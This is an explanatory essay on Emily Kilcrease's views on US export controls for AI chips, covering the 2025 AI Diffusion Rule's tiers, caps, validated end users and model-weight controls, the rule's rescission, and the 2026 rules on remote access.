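# Emily Kilcrease on the AI Diffusion Rule and Worldwide Controls on AI Chips

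## What the AI Diffusion Rule did, and who Emily Kilcrease is

Emily Kilcrease directs the energy, economics and security programme at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The United States already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the AI Diffusion Rule extended a licence requirement to every country. Her views on the rule concern how far American control over these chips should reach. Her background is relevant because she spent much of her government career on trade and foreign investment, where she handled security restrictions alongside commercial negotiations.

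Kilcrease started at the Interior Department, on trade and environment policy, and then oversaw the Commerce Department's part in the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks. She moved to the National Security Council, which coordinates policy for the president, as a director for international trade, investment and development, and later became a deputy assistant US trade representative. In that job, according to a biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and has heard her testify, she led the trade office's CFIUS work and played a lead role in drafting new CFIUS regulations on critical technology and personal data. The biography adds that she worked on the "Phase One" trade agreement with China and coordinated the office's policy work on export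 controls, the legal rules that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology may go to a foreign country or person. It lists no post in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces those controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It was an interim final rule, a regulation that takes legal effect before the public has commented and that the agency may change afterwards. The rule took effect on the day of release and appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, two days later. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to start complying, and the public had until then to comment. Some of the security standards for data centres had a later deadline of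 15 January 2026. Compliance never really began, because in May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the government's aims. The government wanted the world's use of AI to be built on American technology, to make it hard for adversaries to use advanced AI for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or mass surveillance, and to keep the training of the most advanced ("frontier") models in the United States. These aims are in tension, because the first calls for selling chips widely and the other two call for restricting sales. Most of the rule's provisions distinguished between buyers and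 between quantities so that the government could do both.

### The licence and the three tiers

The rule would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any destination. BIS had required licences for advanced chips going to China since 2022, and had later added other countries of concern and Chinese-owned companies wherever they operated. It gave two reasons for extending the requirement worldwide. Chinese companies had reportedly bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries that the controls did not cover, and a worldwide requirement would let the government see where chips went and who used them.

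The worldwide licence requirement covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if they also had high enough performance for their area, and computers containing such chips. CSET's *BIS 2023 Update Explainer* describes TPP as a measure of how many operations a chip can perform per second; the official formula also weights the operations by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The requirement also applied to chips made outside the United States if they depended on American technology. BIS let chips go almost anywhere without a licence if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. The same applied to chips passing through private companies' factories and warehouses, provided that nobody there used them to train AI.

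The rule then treated buyers differently depending on their country, with countries split into three groups commonly called tiers. The first tier held 18 close allies and partners. Twelve were European: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The third tier held Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and BIS would continue to presume denial of licences for them. The middle tier held all other countries, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and some EU members, such as Poland and Portugal.

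A buyer's tier depended on both its own location and where its ultimate parent company was based, so a German subsidiary of a Chinese firm faced the rules for China.

Sales to the 18 allies were almost unrestricted, though the White House said that no restrictions applied. A buyer there needed no licence but had to sign a one-time certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips on to companies outside the allied group without permission. The seller had to file the certificate with BIS only if the buyer's chips reached 253 million TPP in total, or about 16,000 of the Nvidia chips discussed below.

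### Caps and small orders, in chips

The rule set quantity limits for the middle tier in TPP, which is easier to understand when converted into chips. The usual reference is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. BIS allowed small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced chips, or about 15,800 TPP per chip. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* identifies the chip as the H100. This is consistent with an estimate from IFP, a think tank, which puts the H100 at almost ten times the control threshold of 1,600 TPP.

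The cap on each middle-tier country was 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. BIS would review licence applications with a presumption of approval up to that total and deny them beyond it. A country could have its cap doubled if its government gave Washington assurances about protecting the technology. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count towards the cap, and chips that broke or left the country stopped counting. Each application needed a purchase order and licences generally lasted a year, which would have made it harder for a company to reserve part of the national cap on speculation.

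The cap was the same for every country in the middle tier, so India and Malta each got 50,000 chips. Because it counted processing performance, a buyer of newer hardware got fewer chips. A chip with twice the H100's TPP used up the allowance twice as fast.

Small orders were exempt from the cap. Any one buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence, and the White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders, especially from universities, hospitals and research organisations, to fall under this exception. To prevent evasion, BIS counted the allowance at the level of the ultimate parent, so a company could not multiply it by ordering through subsidiaries, and required the chips to come directly from the exporter, with no distributor in between. But the allowance renewed each January, so a buyer who used all of it every year could have collected about 5,100 H100s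 by the end of 2027.

| Limit for the middle tier | TPP | Approximate H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

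### Validated end users

The last two rows cover a separate route, for validated end users. These are data-centre operators that BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS opened the programme to data centres in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule later split it in two.

Universal status was for companies from the United States and the 18 allies. One approval let such a company build data centres anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, but it could place no more than 25 percent of its total computing power outside this allied group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. The percentages applied to the combined computing power of the company, its parents and its subsidiaries, so the more it built at home and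 in allied countries, the more it could place elsewhere.

Companies from the middle tier could also get National status, which BIS granted one country at a time. It came with a fixed ceiling for each company in each country instead of percentages, and the ceiling rose every quarter, from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5.06 billion in 2027. BIS based the ceiling on the size of cluster it expected developers to need for the most advanced models, and set it about twelve months, or one generation, behind that.

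Approval came with heavy conditions, listed in full in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulation in an archive of AI policy documents. Operators had to meet a US federal security standard for sensitive cloud systems and have an outside assessor attest to it every year. They had to vet staff for ties to the governments and militaries of arms-embargoed countries, end their reliance on advanced chips from Chinese companies, and account to BIS for their own chips twice a year. The server core could have no windows, and operators needed either a guard patrolling around the clock or an alarm system that brought a response within 15 minutes. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they would verify that chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

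### One order, followed through

Suppose an Indian cloud company had wanted to buy 60,000 H100s in the second quarter of 2025. At about 15,800 TPP each, the order would have totaled roughly 949 million TPP.

The small-order exception would have covered 1,700 of the chips. An ordinary licence would not have covered the rest, because the order alone exceeded India's cap through 2027. If the Indian government had given the assurances needed to double the cap, the order would have fitted, as long as other Indian buyers had taken fewer than about 40,000 chips.

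As a national validated end user, the company would have had its own ceiling, which was 949.5 million TPP in that quarter, and the order would have fit just under it. The ceiling was 40,000 chips one quarter earlier and 170,000 a year later. The order also would not have counted against India's cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the example of a company that starts under ordinary licences, which count against the host country's cap, and then gains national status and its own allocation.

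Even so, the company might not have controlled the timing. One paragraph of the regulation made national status for middle-tier companies depend on an arrangement between their government and the US government, but another said only that the two governments might seek assurances first.

An Indian company could not get universal status, but it could have rented computing power from an American company that had it. The 7 percent limit would then have applied to the American company. For 60,000 H100s in India to make up no more than 7 percent of its computing power, that company would have needed the equivalent of about 857,000 H100s in total, with at least half of that power in the United States. Only a very large operator could have supplied the 60,000 chips this way. A smaller American firm would have had to seek national status for India.

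### Model weights, and chips for rent

Besides chips, the rule controlled model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and a thief can quickly copy them anywhere. BIS therefore required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose weights are unpublished) trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. It used the number of operations as a proxy for capability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. BIS would deny licences by default for recipients based outside the United States and the 18 allies. Allied companies could receive the weights without a licence, and could even store them in a middle-tier country if the building met the security standards.

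The rule exempted open-weight models. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being. A closed model also no longer needed a licence once a stronger open-weight model existed, since there would be little reason to steal the weaker one. The rule placed no new restrictions on using a finished model over the internet without access to its weights.

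The control on weights limited what Chinese companies could do with chips they used remotely, which a control on chips alone could not. A Chinese company that rents chips in a foreign data centre, an arrangement known as remote access, needs no chip licence because no chip crosses a border. But if the company trained a model there and wanted to run it at home, it would have to export the weights, and the rule required a licence that BIS would presume to refuse. The rule treated the weights as subject to American law even when the training happened abroad, as long as it ran on controlled chips.

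BIS then made cloud providers responsible for watching for this. It warned providers, in the United States and elsewhere, that training a model above the threshold for any company based outside the allied group created a substantial risk of an unlicensed export, and that they could be liable for aiding one. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to take the weights abroad, and if so to apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. Buyers in allied countries promised in their certificates not to rent out their chips for such training without BIS's permission. The same prohibition applied to validated end users and to their parents and subsidiaries. None of these clauses singled out China, so they would also have applied to an Indian or Israeli developer that wanted to rent chips for a model of that size.

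These restrictions still allowed a good deal. A Chinese company could rent chips to run a model it already had, or to train one below the threshold, and the control on weights no longer applied if it published the result. The threshold could also move, because the exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one applied regardless of either model's nationality. A strong enough open-weight release from a Chinese laboratory would therefore have exempted every weaker closed model, American or Chinese, from the control on weights.

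## Her view of controls that reach beyond China

Kilcrease had been writing about chip controls for two years when BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule. The controls initially focused on China, but even then her main worry was how other countries would respond.

### The 2022 ban

BIS imposed the first controls on 7 October 2022. Kilcrease described them three months later in *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023), published in the online national security magazine War on the Rocks. The controls cut China off from advanced AI chips, stopped Chinese companies from having such chips made in foreign factories, blocked American chipmaking tools, and barred Americans from working in parts of China's chip industry. Washington had previously accepted that China's commercial technology would improve, and had tried to stay about two generations ahead. It now wanted to stop China's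 progress in supercomputing, AI and advanced chips altogether, because these would help the Chinese military even where nobody could point to a direct military use. "We said there are key tech areas that China should not advance in," Kilcrease told Alex Palmer for *'An Act of War'* (2023), a New York Times Magazine article, adding that the same areas would drive future economic growth.

She called the controls a risky gamble because the United States was giving up leverage it could have used over China later to hold China back now. She thought the controls would work in the short term because American companies dominated chipmaking tools and AI chip design. In the longer term, she expected foreign companies to sell China whatever American companies no longer could, which she called backfilling.

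Her remedy was to persuade the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to adopt similar, though not necessarily identical, controls. The American rules stopped US companies from shipping anything to certain Chinese factories, even pencils. She would happily have accepted a deal in which the Dutch and Japanese restricted more of their tools but kept selling items like pencils.

Kilcrease also thought the controls hurt companies whose governments Washington needed to win over. SK hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan ran chip factories in China, and the United States had given foreign companies only temporary licences to keep supplying such plants. She wanted licences of at least five years, with a clear policy for what came afterwards, so that the companies could leave China in an orderly way if they had to.

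The problem most relevant to the Diffusion Rule came from extraterritorial controls, under which the United States claims authority over goods made in other countries with American technology. In its dealings with China, Washington had used such controls only against Huawei until October 2022, when it applied them to whole sectors. Kilcrease warned that partners could see this as bullying. She proposed exempting any country that adopted similar controls of its own, as the United States had done for 37 countries when it restricted exports to Russia. She argued that if enough countries joined, extraterritorial controls would become unnecessary, and the partners' own officials could help with enforcement. In her worst case, Washington would fail to get agreement and extend its controls to foreign chipmaking tools.

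She thought it fair for allies to ask how far the new policy would go, but she was thinking of its expansion into other technologies, such as biotechnology and quantum computing. She didn't discuss limits on how many chips India or Poland could buy.

### Workarounds and wider bans

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both high processing performance and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded by making versions of its main chips for the Chinese market with slower connections, at 400 and 300 gigabytes per second. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes this workaround and another gap. Because the rule mainly targeted buyers inside China, a Chinese company could try to get chips through a subsidiary or partner abroad.

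BIS tried to close both gaps in October 2023. It dropped the test of connection speed and restricted weaker chips that performed well for their size. It also extended the restrictions to 43 more countries with strong ties to China. This was the first big step from a control on China to a control on third countries, but it was milder than it sounds. In staff reactions that CNAS (2023) published the same day, Thomas Krueger, an adjunct fellow in Kilcrease's programme, pointed out that BIS would presume approval for listed countries that were not under an arms embargo. Companies there had to apply for chips but could expect to get them.

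Kilcrease's reaction in the same collection was more favorable than her article nine months earlier. She saw closer alignment with allies and a better understanding of how companies legally got around the controls. But she said the new rules did not solve the problem of access to computing power through the cloud, and that the United States was badly prepared for China's push to dominate the market for older chips. She also wrote that the controls, though justified on security grounds, made it harder for the United States to compete worldwide. She told Foreign Policy that she doubted the update would "shift the landscape as significantly" as the 2022 rules (Iyengar 2023).

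The extension to third countries looks larger in hindsight, because the Diffusion Rule took the same approach much further. Kilcrease did not single it out, but two of her colleagues did. Krueger worried that questions about cloud customers and government users would slow the licence reviews, and that BIS might attach conditions that exporters could not meet. Tim Fist expected the wider licence requirement to make smuggling harder.

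Kilcrease returned to the drawbacks of acting alone in January 2024, in testimony to the Senate banking committee titled *U.S. Economic Security Strategy, Authorities, and Bureaucratic Capacity*. She gave the example of satellites. The United States had restricted exports of satellite technology to China, but Europe had not, and European companies helped China develop its satellites. In such cases, she said, America loses revenue and barely slows China down, which is "the worst of both worlds." But she said unilateral controls can work for a while and are sometimes necessary to get allies to act. She also asked Congress to require evaluations of new kinds of export controls, including extraterritorial ones.

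According to CSIS, investigative reporters found smuggling operations with some bulk orders worth more than $100 million, including entire servers. In December 2024 BIS expanded the controls again. It told exporters to check more carefully where their products ended up, banned sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and added 140 companies to its blacklist. It also claimed authority over more chipmaking tools made outside the United States, to stop companies from escaping the controls by moving production abroad.

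The claim over foreign-made tools looks like the worst case from Kilcrease's 2023 article, but the circumstances were better than she had feared. Japan and the Netherlands had adopted their own controls by then, and Washington offered exemptions to countries such as Germany, South Korea and Singapore to encourage them to follow, much as she had suggested. Allies may not have minded a similar, earlier extension in October 2023. Krueger assumed that the Dutch and Japanese had agreed to it, and thought the Dutch might have welcomed it because it spared them some pressure from Beijing.

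By the end of 2024, BIS had restricted the best chips, weaker chips that could replace them in bulk, and sales to dozens of countries from which chips might reach China. Chinese companies could still obtain computing power by smuggling chips through other countries or renting chips abroad. The Diffusion Rule addressed smuggling with a worldwide licence requirement and caps, and renting mainly with its control on model weights. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a news report that SpaceDaily carried that the rule would make it hard for competitors to use smuggling and remote access.

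### What she discussed in January 2025

Kilcrease discussed this expansion, and later the rule itself, in three podcast episodes between October 2024 and January 2025. None has a public transcript, and the programme notes list topics but not her opinions.

In October 2024 she discussed the subject on the podcast she hosts with her CNAS colleague Geoffrey Gertz. According to the notes for *U.S. Chip Controls and the Future of AI Compute* (2024), the two discussed why the aim of denying China computing power for frontier AI had led to "an ever expanding set of new export controls." Their guests spoke about the Middle East's AI plans and about countries that want their own AI infrastructure, so the episode covered places to which the rule would cap chip exports three months later.

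On 16 January 2025, three days after BIS released the rule, the hosts of *Derisky Business* discussed it with Paul Scharre, CNAS's executive vice president, in the episode *Biden’s Big Bet to Control AI Diffusion with Paul Scharre* (2025). According to the show's notes, they also discussed the prospects for a global regime to control the spread of AI. Amazon, which partly funds the show, buys AI chips in very large numbers for its cloud business, and the rule would have limited how much of its computing power it could place in middle-tier countries.

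Francesca Ghiretti interviewed Kilcrease on 27 January for *Implications for Partners of the AI Diffusion Framework with Emily Kilcrease* (2025), an episode of the podcast Geoeconomic Competition. They discussed which parts of the rule were new, how those parts affected American partners, and whether the rule might become a blueprint for later economic security measures.

### The deal with Japan and the Netherlands

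In July 2025 War on the Rocks asked Kilcrease to look back at her 2023 article, and published her answers as *Choking on Export Controls?* (2025). The main test of her advice was the understanding that Washington had reached with Japan and the Netherlands by early 2023. Rhodium Group's *Running on Ice* describes it as a restriction on the tools needed to make advanced logic chips, which do calculations. The Dutch part covered some older lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. These machines mattered because the Chinese manufacturer SMIC used similar ones to make a surprisingly advanced chip for a Huawei phone in 2023. It did this by building up each pattern in several exposures.

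Kilcrease judged the deal a political success because three governments had imposed joint controls in peacetime, outside the established international regimes, to deal with a problem specific to China. She credited persistent diplomacy, detailed technical talks and a clear security case, along with goodwill that the Biden administration had built by working closely with Europe and Japan on measures against Russia.

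But she also called it "a single tactical victory." Japan and the Netherlands never matched every American measure. For example, they did not stop their citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip factories.

Part of the explanation is legal. Kilcrease had told the Senate that most allies can only impose controls that an international regime has already agreed on. One such regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus and includes Russia. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Could Not Wait' for Allies to Impose Similar Chip Controls* (2023), BIS official Thea Kendler accused Russia of holding up new controls. Allen and Goldston's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025) describes where the laws of the main chip-producing allies fall short of American powers.

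The United States imposed the Diffusion Rule alone, but that doesn't by itself contradict her account of the deal. It had also acted alone in October 2022, and reached an understanding with the Dutch and Japanese within months. A defender of the rule could have hoped for a similar understanding this time, especially since governments could double their country's cap by giving assurances.

In 2023, Washington needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop their own companies from selling chipmaking tools to China, whereas the Diffusion Rule limited what other countries could buy for themselves. Washington could impose those limits without anyone's consent because the chips depended on American technology. But it still needed those countries' help against smugglers, who use their ports and warehouses, and they had much less reason to cooperate.

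The rule also fell short of her 2023 proposal to exempt countries that adopt similar controls. It exempted the 18 allies from most of its restrictions but set no clear conditions for Poland or India to join them.

Cold War history gives reason to take the friction seriously. The Western allies coordinated their restrictions on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for policy on China, finds that the committee had very favourable conditions for cooperation and still suffered from mistrust and violations. When the United States grew frustrated with its allies' enforcement and imposed extraterritorial controls on them, it caused political crises in its alliances.

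### Objections to the tiers and caps

Critics of the rule worried both about American companies and about how the middle-tier countries would react.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published the commercial argument ten days after the release, in *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025). It argued that American chip companies' worldwide sales help pay for the next generation of chips, which keeps the United States ahead. Restricting sales to about 150 countries would reduce that revenue and lead those countries to look for other suppliers, including Chinese ones. Brookings also expected the few large cloud companies with universal approval to become a cartel. Each would concentrate on about three big markets because of its percentage limits, and most other countries would get very little.

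This overstates how strict the rule was. Those limits applied only to companies with universal approval. Buyers in the middle tier could still place small orders without a licence, and a country's ordinary cap of about 50,000 H100s was large for most of the 150 countries.

Nvidia said that the rule "would do nothing to enhance US security," though it had an interest in selling more chips. Opposition went beyond the industry. Semafor reported that Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had warned the Biden administration that strict new controls would cede ground to China.

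In CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Barath Harithas expected middle-tier countries to get all the American chips they could rather than simply switch to China. Meanwhile, richer ones such as India and the Gulf states would begin to invest in their own alternative, which would not match Nvidia's best chips but would be good enough for many uses and free of American control. He also expected developers in these countries to turn to open-weight models, with China as the leading contributor.

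The caps would allow fewer chips with each generation of hardware. Harithas calculated that an allowance of 50,000 H100s equalled about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about 13,000 GB300s. Some countries had already invested heavily in data centres. Malaysia had 100 megawatts of capacity in 2023 and was on course for about 3,500 by 2027. It also illustrated BIS's concern, since analysts expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease more than 600 of those megawatts.

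Some middle-tier countries stood to gain from the rule. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia already needed a licence for any advanced chip, and the rule would have let them place small orders without one.

Supporters replied that the caps would affect few countries, because the United States and the 18 allies already had more than three quarters of the world's AI data-centre capacity. Harithas accepted the figure but thought it was beside the point, because forbidding a country to compete is different from telling it that it was never going to win. That difference explains why governments would resent the rule, but not how many of them had the money to build an alternative.

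China could not have filled the gap quickly either. Harithas himself put Huawei one to two generations behind Nvidia, and cited a forecast that China would make 1.8 million of Huawei's main AI chips by the end of 2025, while American companies installed 14.3 million AI chips in the United States. China would probably keep most of its chips for domestic use. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, defended controls in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* and added that leaders of DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba had acknowledged that American restrictions affected their companies. So the Brookings warning about lost customers was weak for the first few years. But Harithas was claiming that, over a longer period, a large enough group of restricted buyers attracts new suppliers. In 2023, Kilcrease had said much the same about China.

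How much that longer period matters depends on how soon one expects AI to become decisive. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the caps to a belief that scale, especially in computing power, would probably produce major breakthroughs within a decade. Harithas conceded that someone who expects them in two or three years can accept a good deal of resentment in India or Malaysia. It is unknown how these countries would have responded, because companies never had to comply.

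In earlier statements, Kilcrease shared the critics' concerns about foreign competitors and alienated partners, but like the rule's supporters, she thought that security could justify the costs and that Washington sometimes had to act first. Her CNAS colleagues endorsed the rule's core security aims "despite its risks" in *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025). Her articles and testimony on chip controls from 2023 and 2024 predate the rule's tiers and caps, and she took no position on either in the part of her July 2025 interview available without a subscription.

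## The rescission, and what should take the rule's place

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and write a replacement. BIS would not enforce the rule in the meantime. According to the law firm Steptoe, the administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and undermined the country's diplomatic relations. Critics, including several large American technology companies, had been making both arguments since January, though some AI companies supported the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" of sharing American AI technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. He did not say when the replacement would come or what it would contain.

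BIS put the Diffusion Rule into force through the Federal Register and would have to repeal it the same way. In May 2025 it only promised to do so, and Steptoe described the rescission as still incomplete. When BIS announced a new rule on one of the same problems eighteen months later, it did not mention the Diffusion Rule, so it is uncertain whether BIS ever formally withdrew it. This makes little difference to companies while BIS declines to enforce the rule, but if it is still in the regulations, a later administration could revive it without writing a new one.

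### What lapsed, and the guidance that BIS issued

The older restrictions on China stayed in force, as did the licence requirement for the countries BIS had added in 2023. The worldwide licence requirement and the caps lapsed, along with the control on AI model weights, which had been the first export control of its kind.

The rescission removed the rule's main check on Chinese companies that rented chips abroad, and that loss mattered most for remote access. Without the check, a Chinese company could rent a cluster in Malaysia, train a model of any size and download the weights, unless an older rule prevented it.

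Along with the announcement, BIS issued three guidance documents on how it reads the older rules, in an attempt to stretch them. In the document on remote access, BIS warned that companies might need a licence to provide chips for training AI models that would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China or another arms-embargoed country. One of its examples was an exporter who knows that a foreign data centre will use the chips to train models for a Chinese company. "Knowing" included being aware that this was highly probable. BIS added that it could blacklist foreign companies for training models that might support such uses, even if they had broken no rule.

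The guidance is a weaker control than the rule it replaced. Under the Diffusion Rule, a cloud provider had to ask how large the model was and where the weights were going. Now it has to judge what the model is for, which is much harder, because a language model trained for a shopping app can also summarise intercepted messages. A cautious provider might turn away every Chinese company that wanted to train a large model, while a less cautious one could say it had no reason to suspect anything.

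The document on smuggling listed eleven warning signs and told companies how to check new customers and data centres. Under the worldwide licence requirement, BIS would have seen large orders before they shipped, but without it the agency depended on sellers to notice that something was wrong.

In the remaining document, BIS said it would presume that certain advanced Chinese chips had been made or designed in violation of American controls, because they relied on American software or on tools derived from American technology. Anyone in the world who bought, sold or used them therefore risked penalties. Critics of the Diffusion Rule had feared that restricted countries would turn to Chinese suppliers, and BIS was now threatening companies that did. Kilcrease had warned in 2023 that this kind of extraterritorial claim could look like bullying, and it is hard to reconcile with the administration's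 complaint that the Diffusion Rule harmed diplomatic relations.

Steptoe concluded that the administration was changing its strategy on AI export controls rather than retreating from them. That fairly describes its policy towards China. But for countries such as India and Poland, the change was a large retreat, because nothing in the three documents limited how many chips they could buy.

### The Gulf deals and the CNAS comment

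President Trump was in the Gulf making AI deals the week of the announcement. Kilcrease and her co-host Geoffrey Gertz discussed the deals and the rescission with Paul Scharre on 22 May, in the CNAS podcast episode *AI Diffusion with Paul Scharre* (2025). The episode description lists the consequences for national security among the topics, but there is no public transcript, so there is no written record of Kilcrease's response to the rescission.

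CNAS sent the government its comment on the rule on 29 April, two weeks before the announcement. It lists no authors for the comment, which is therefore evidence of the think tank's position but not necessarily of Kilcrease's. CNAS urged the government to keep the rule's main security aims whether or not it kept the rule, and warned that even a short pause in controls could let buyers stockpile and smuggle chips.

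It proposed much narrower caps that would apply only to countries able to overtake the United States in AI, and it named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Small orders would remain easy everywhere, so that people around the world would build their AI applications on American technology. The narrower caps would have removed much of what governments resented about the middle tier, since few of them had any prospect of overtaking the United States.

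The government dropped the caps altogether and negotiated with the Gulf states instead. That doesn't necessarily contradict the CNAS proposal, because a deal can include security conditions and a cap on chips. But a negotiator can trade that cap away for something else, whereas a cap set by regulation is public and hard to waive quietly.

On remote access, CNAS recommended keeping the protections on model weights. If the government dropped them, CNAS wanted it to make chip licences conditional on "know-your-customer" checks, which require cloud providers to identify who is renting very large amounts of computing power. Once the rule was gone, this fallback could only work in countries that still needed a licence to buy chips. The Gulf states had needed one since 2023, so BIS could have imposed the checks there, but many other countries went back to buying chips without one.

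### What a replacement could control

The main alternatives to the Diffusion Rule were a simpler worldwide licence, deals with individual governments, and narrow rules against smuggling and remote access. The case of the Indian company that wanted 60,000 H100s shows how these alternatives differ.

Under a worldwide licence requirement with no tiers or caps, the company would apply to BIS and wait. BIS would learn who the buyer was and could attach conditions, including checks on cloud customers. But the company could not know in advance how many chips it would get, and officials would have to judge every large order individually, without a formula. A rule that is simpler on paper could therefore easily mean more work for BIS. CNAS had asked the government to match any revision to its capacity to implement and enforce it.

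Under a deal between governments, the answer would depend on what India had negotiated. Washington could ask for secure data centres or help against smugglers, and fit the terms to the country. Steptoe thought countries outside the group of close allies might get better access this way than under the Diffusion Rule. It also mentioned speculation that the administration would bring chip controls into its trade negotiations. Negotiators would then have to weigh security conditions against tariffs. Each deal also covers only one country, so smugglers can move to another.

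With narrow rules, the company would need no licence unless something about the order pointed to smuggling or to Chinese customers. This would be the least trouble for ordinary buyers and cause the least resentment. It would also not limit how much computing power India or Saudi Arabia could accumulate.

Much of the disagreement is about whether China is the only worry. If it is, narrow rules address the problem directly and caps on India are mostly a nuisance. Someone who also worries that a third country could overtake the United States, or host the training of the most advanced models, needs some limit on the quantity of chips. CNAS worried about China and also about a few third countries.

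The administration did not settle on one design. In early 2026 it considered a draft that would have put chip exports through a tiered review, though the Commerce Department said this was not a return to the 2025 rule. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a new approach that combines such a review with export promotion. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for export. CNAS had recommended something similar in its comment, which called for pairing restrictions with American AI offers to allies and partners.

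### The November 2026 rule on remote access

In November 2026 the administration adopted a narrow rule on remote access. BIS (2026) released it on 15 November as an interim final rule, the same legal form as the Diffusion Rule, and it took effect four days later. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. This is unusual because BIS normally writes export controls itself.

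The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule's central requirement is for companies to get a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

Suppose a Malaysian operator wants to buy chips and rent them to ByteDance. A control based only on destination would not stop the sale, because the chips stay in Malaysia. The new rule also covers the operator's customers, so the chips need a licence if ByteDance rents enough of the data centre. The supplier therefore has to find out who will use the chips.

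Much depends on the threshold for "significant". A low threshold would catch a data centre with one mid-sized Chinese tenant, while a high one would let a Chinese company spread its rentals across several operators to stay below it. BIS named no countries in its announcement, but referred to data centres in third countries and to places already "subject to U.S. export restrictions". It said it aimed to bring the rules on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

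In one respect the new rule is stricter than the Diffusion Rule. It counts the computing power that Chinese companies receive, so they can no longer escape the control by publishing the models they train. This matters because the best Chinese laboratories publish their weights, including Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. If that is right, the 2025 control on weights would have missed one of the companies that benefited most from remote access.

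In other respects the new rule restores little. BIS describes a rule on chips and servers, and mentions no tiers, caps, worldwide licence or protection for model weights. Someone who steals an American model's weights from a foreign data centre does not need that data centre's chips to run them at home. BIS also presents remote access as a problem of data centres in third countries, whereas its 2025 warning to cloud providers also covered those in the United States.

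The rule also has to coexist with the January 2026 decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's primer *A Changing Export Control Landscape* found that those sales would help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term. It described mixed signals from Washington, which was willing to license the sales while interest in restricting remote access was growing in Congress. The two policies would be consistent if BIS approved rentals as readily as it approved sales, but then the new rule would restrict Chinese companies less than it appears to.

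### Kilcrease's positions in 2026

By then the government had also returned to controlling models, and more bluntly than in 2025. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the AI company Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone. Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) records that the department revoked the order on 30 June.

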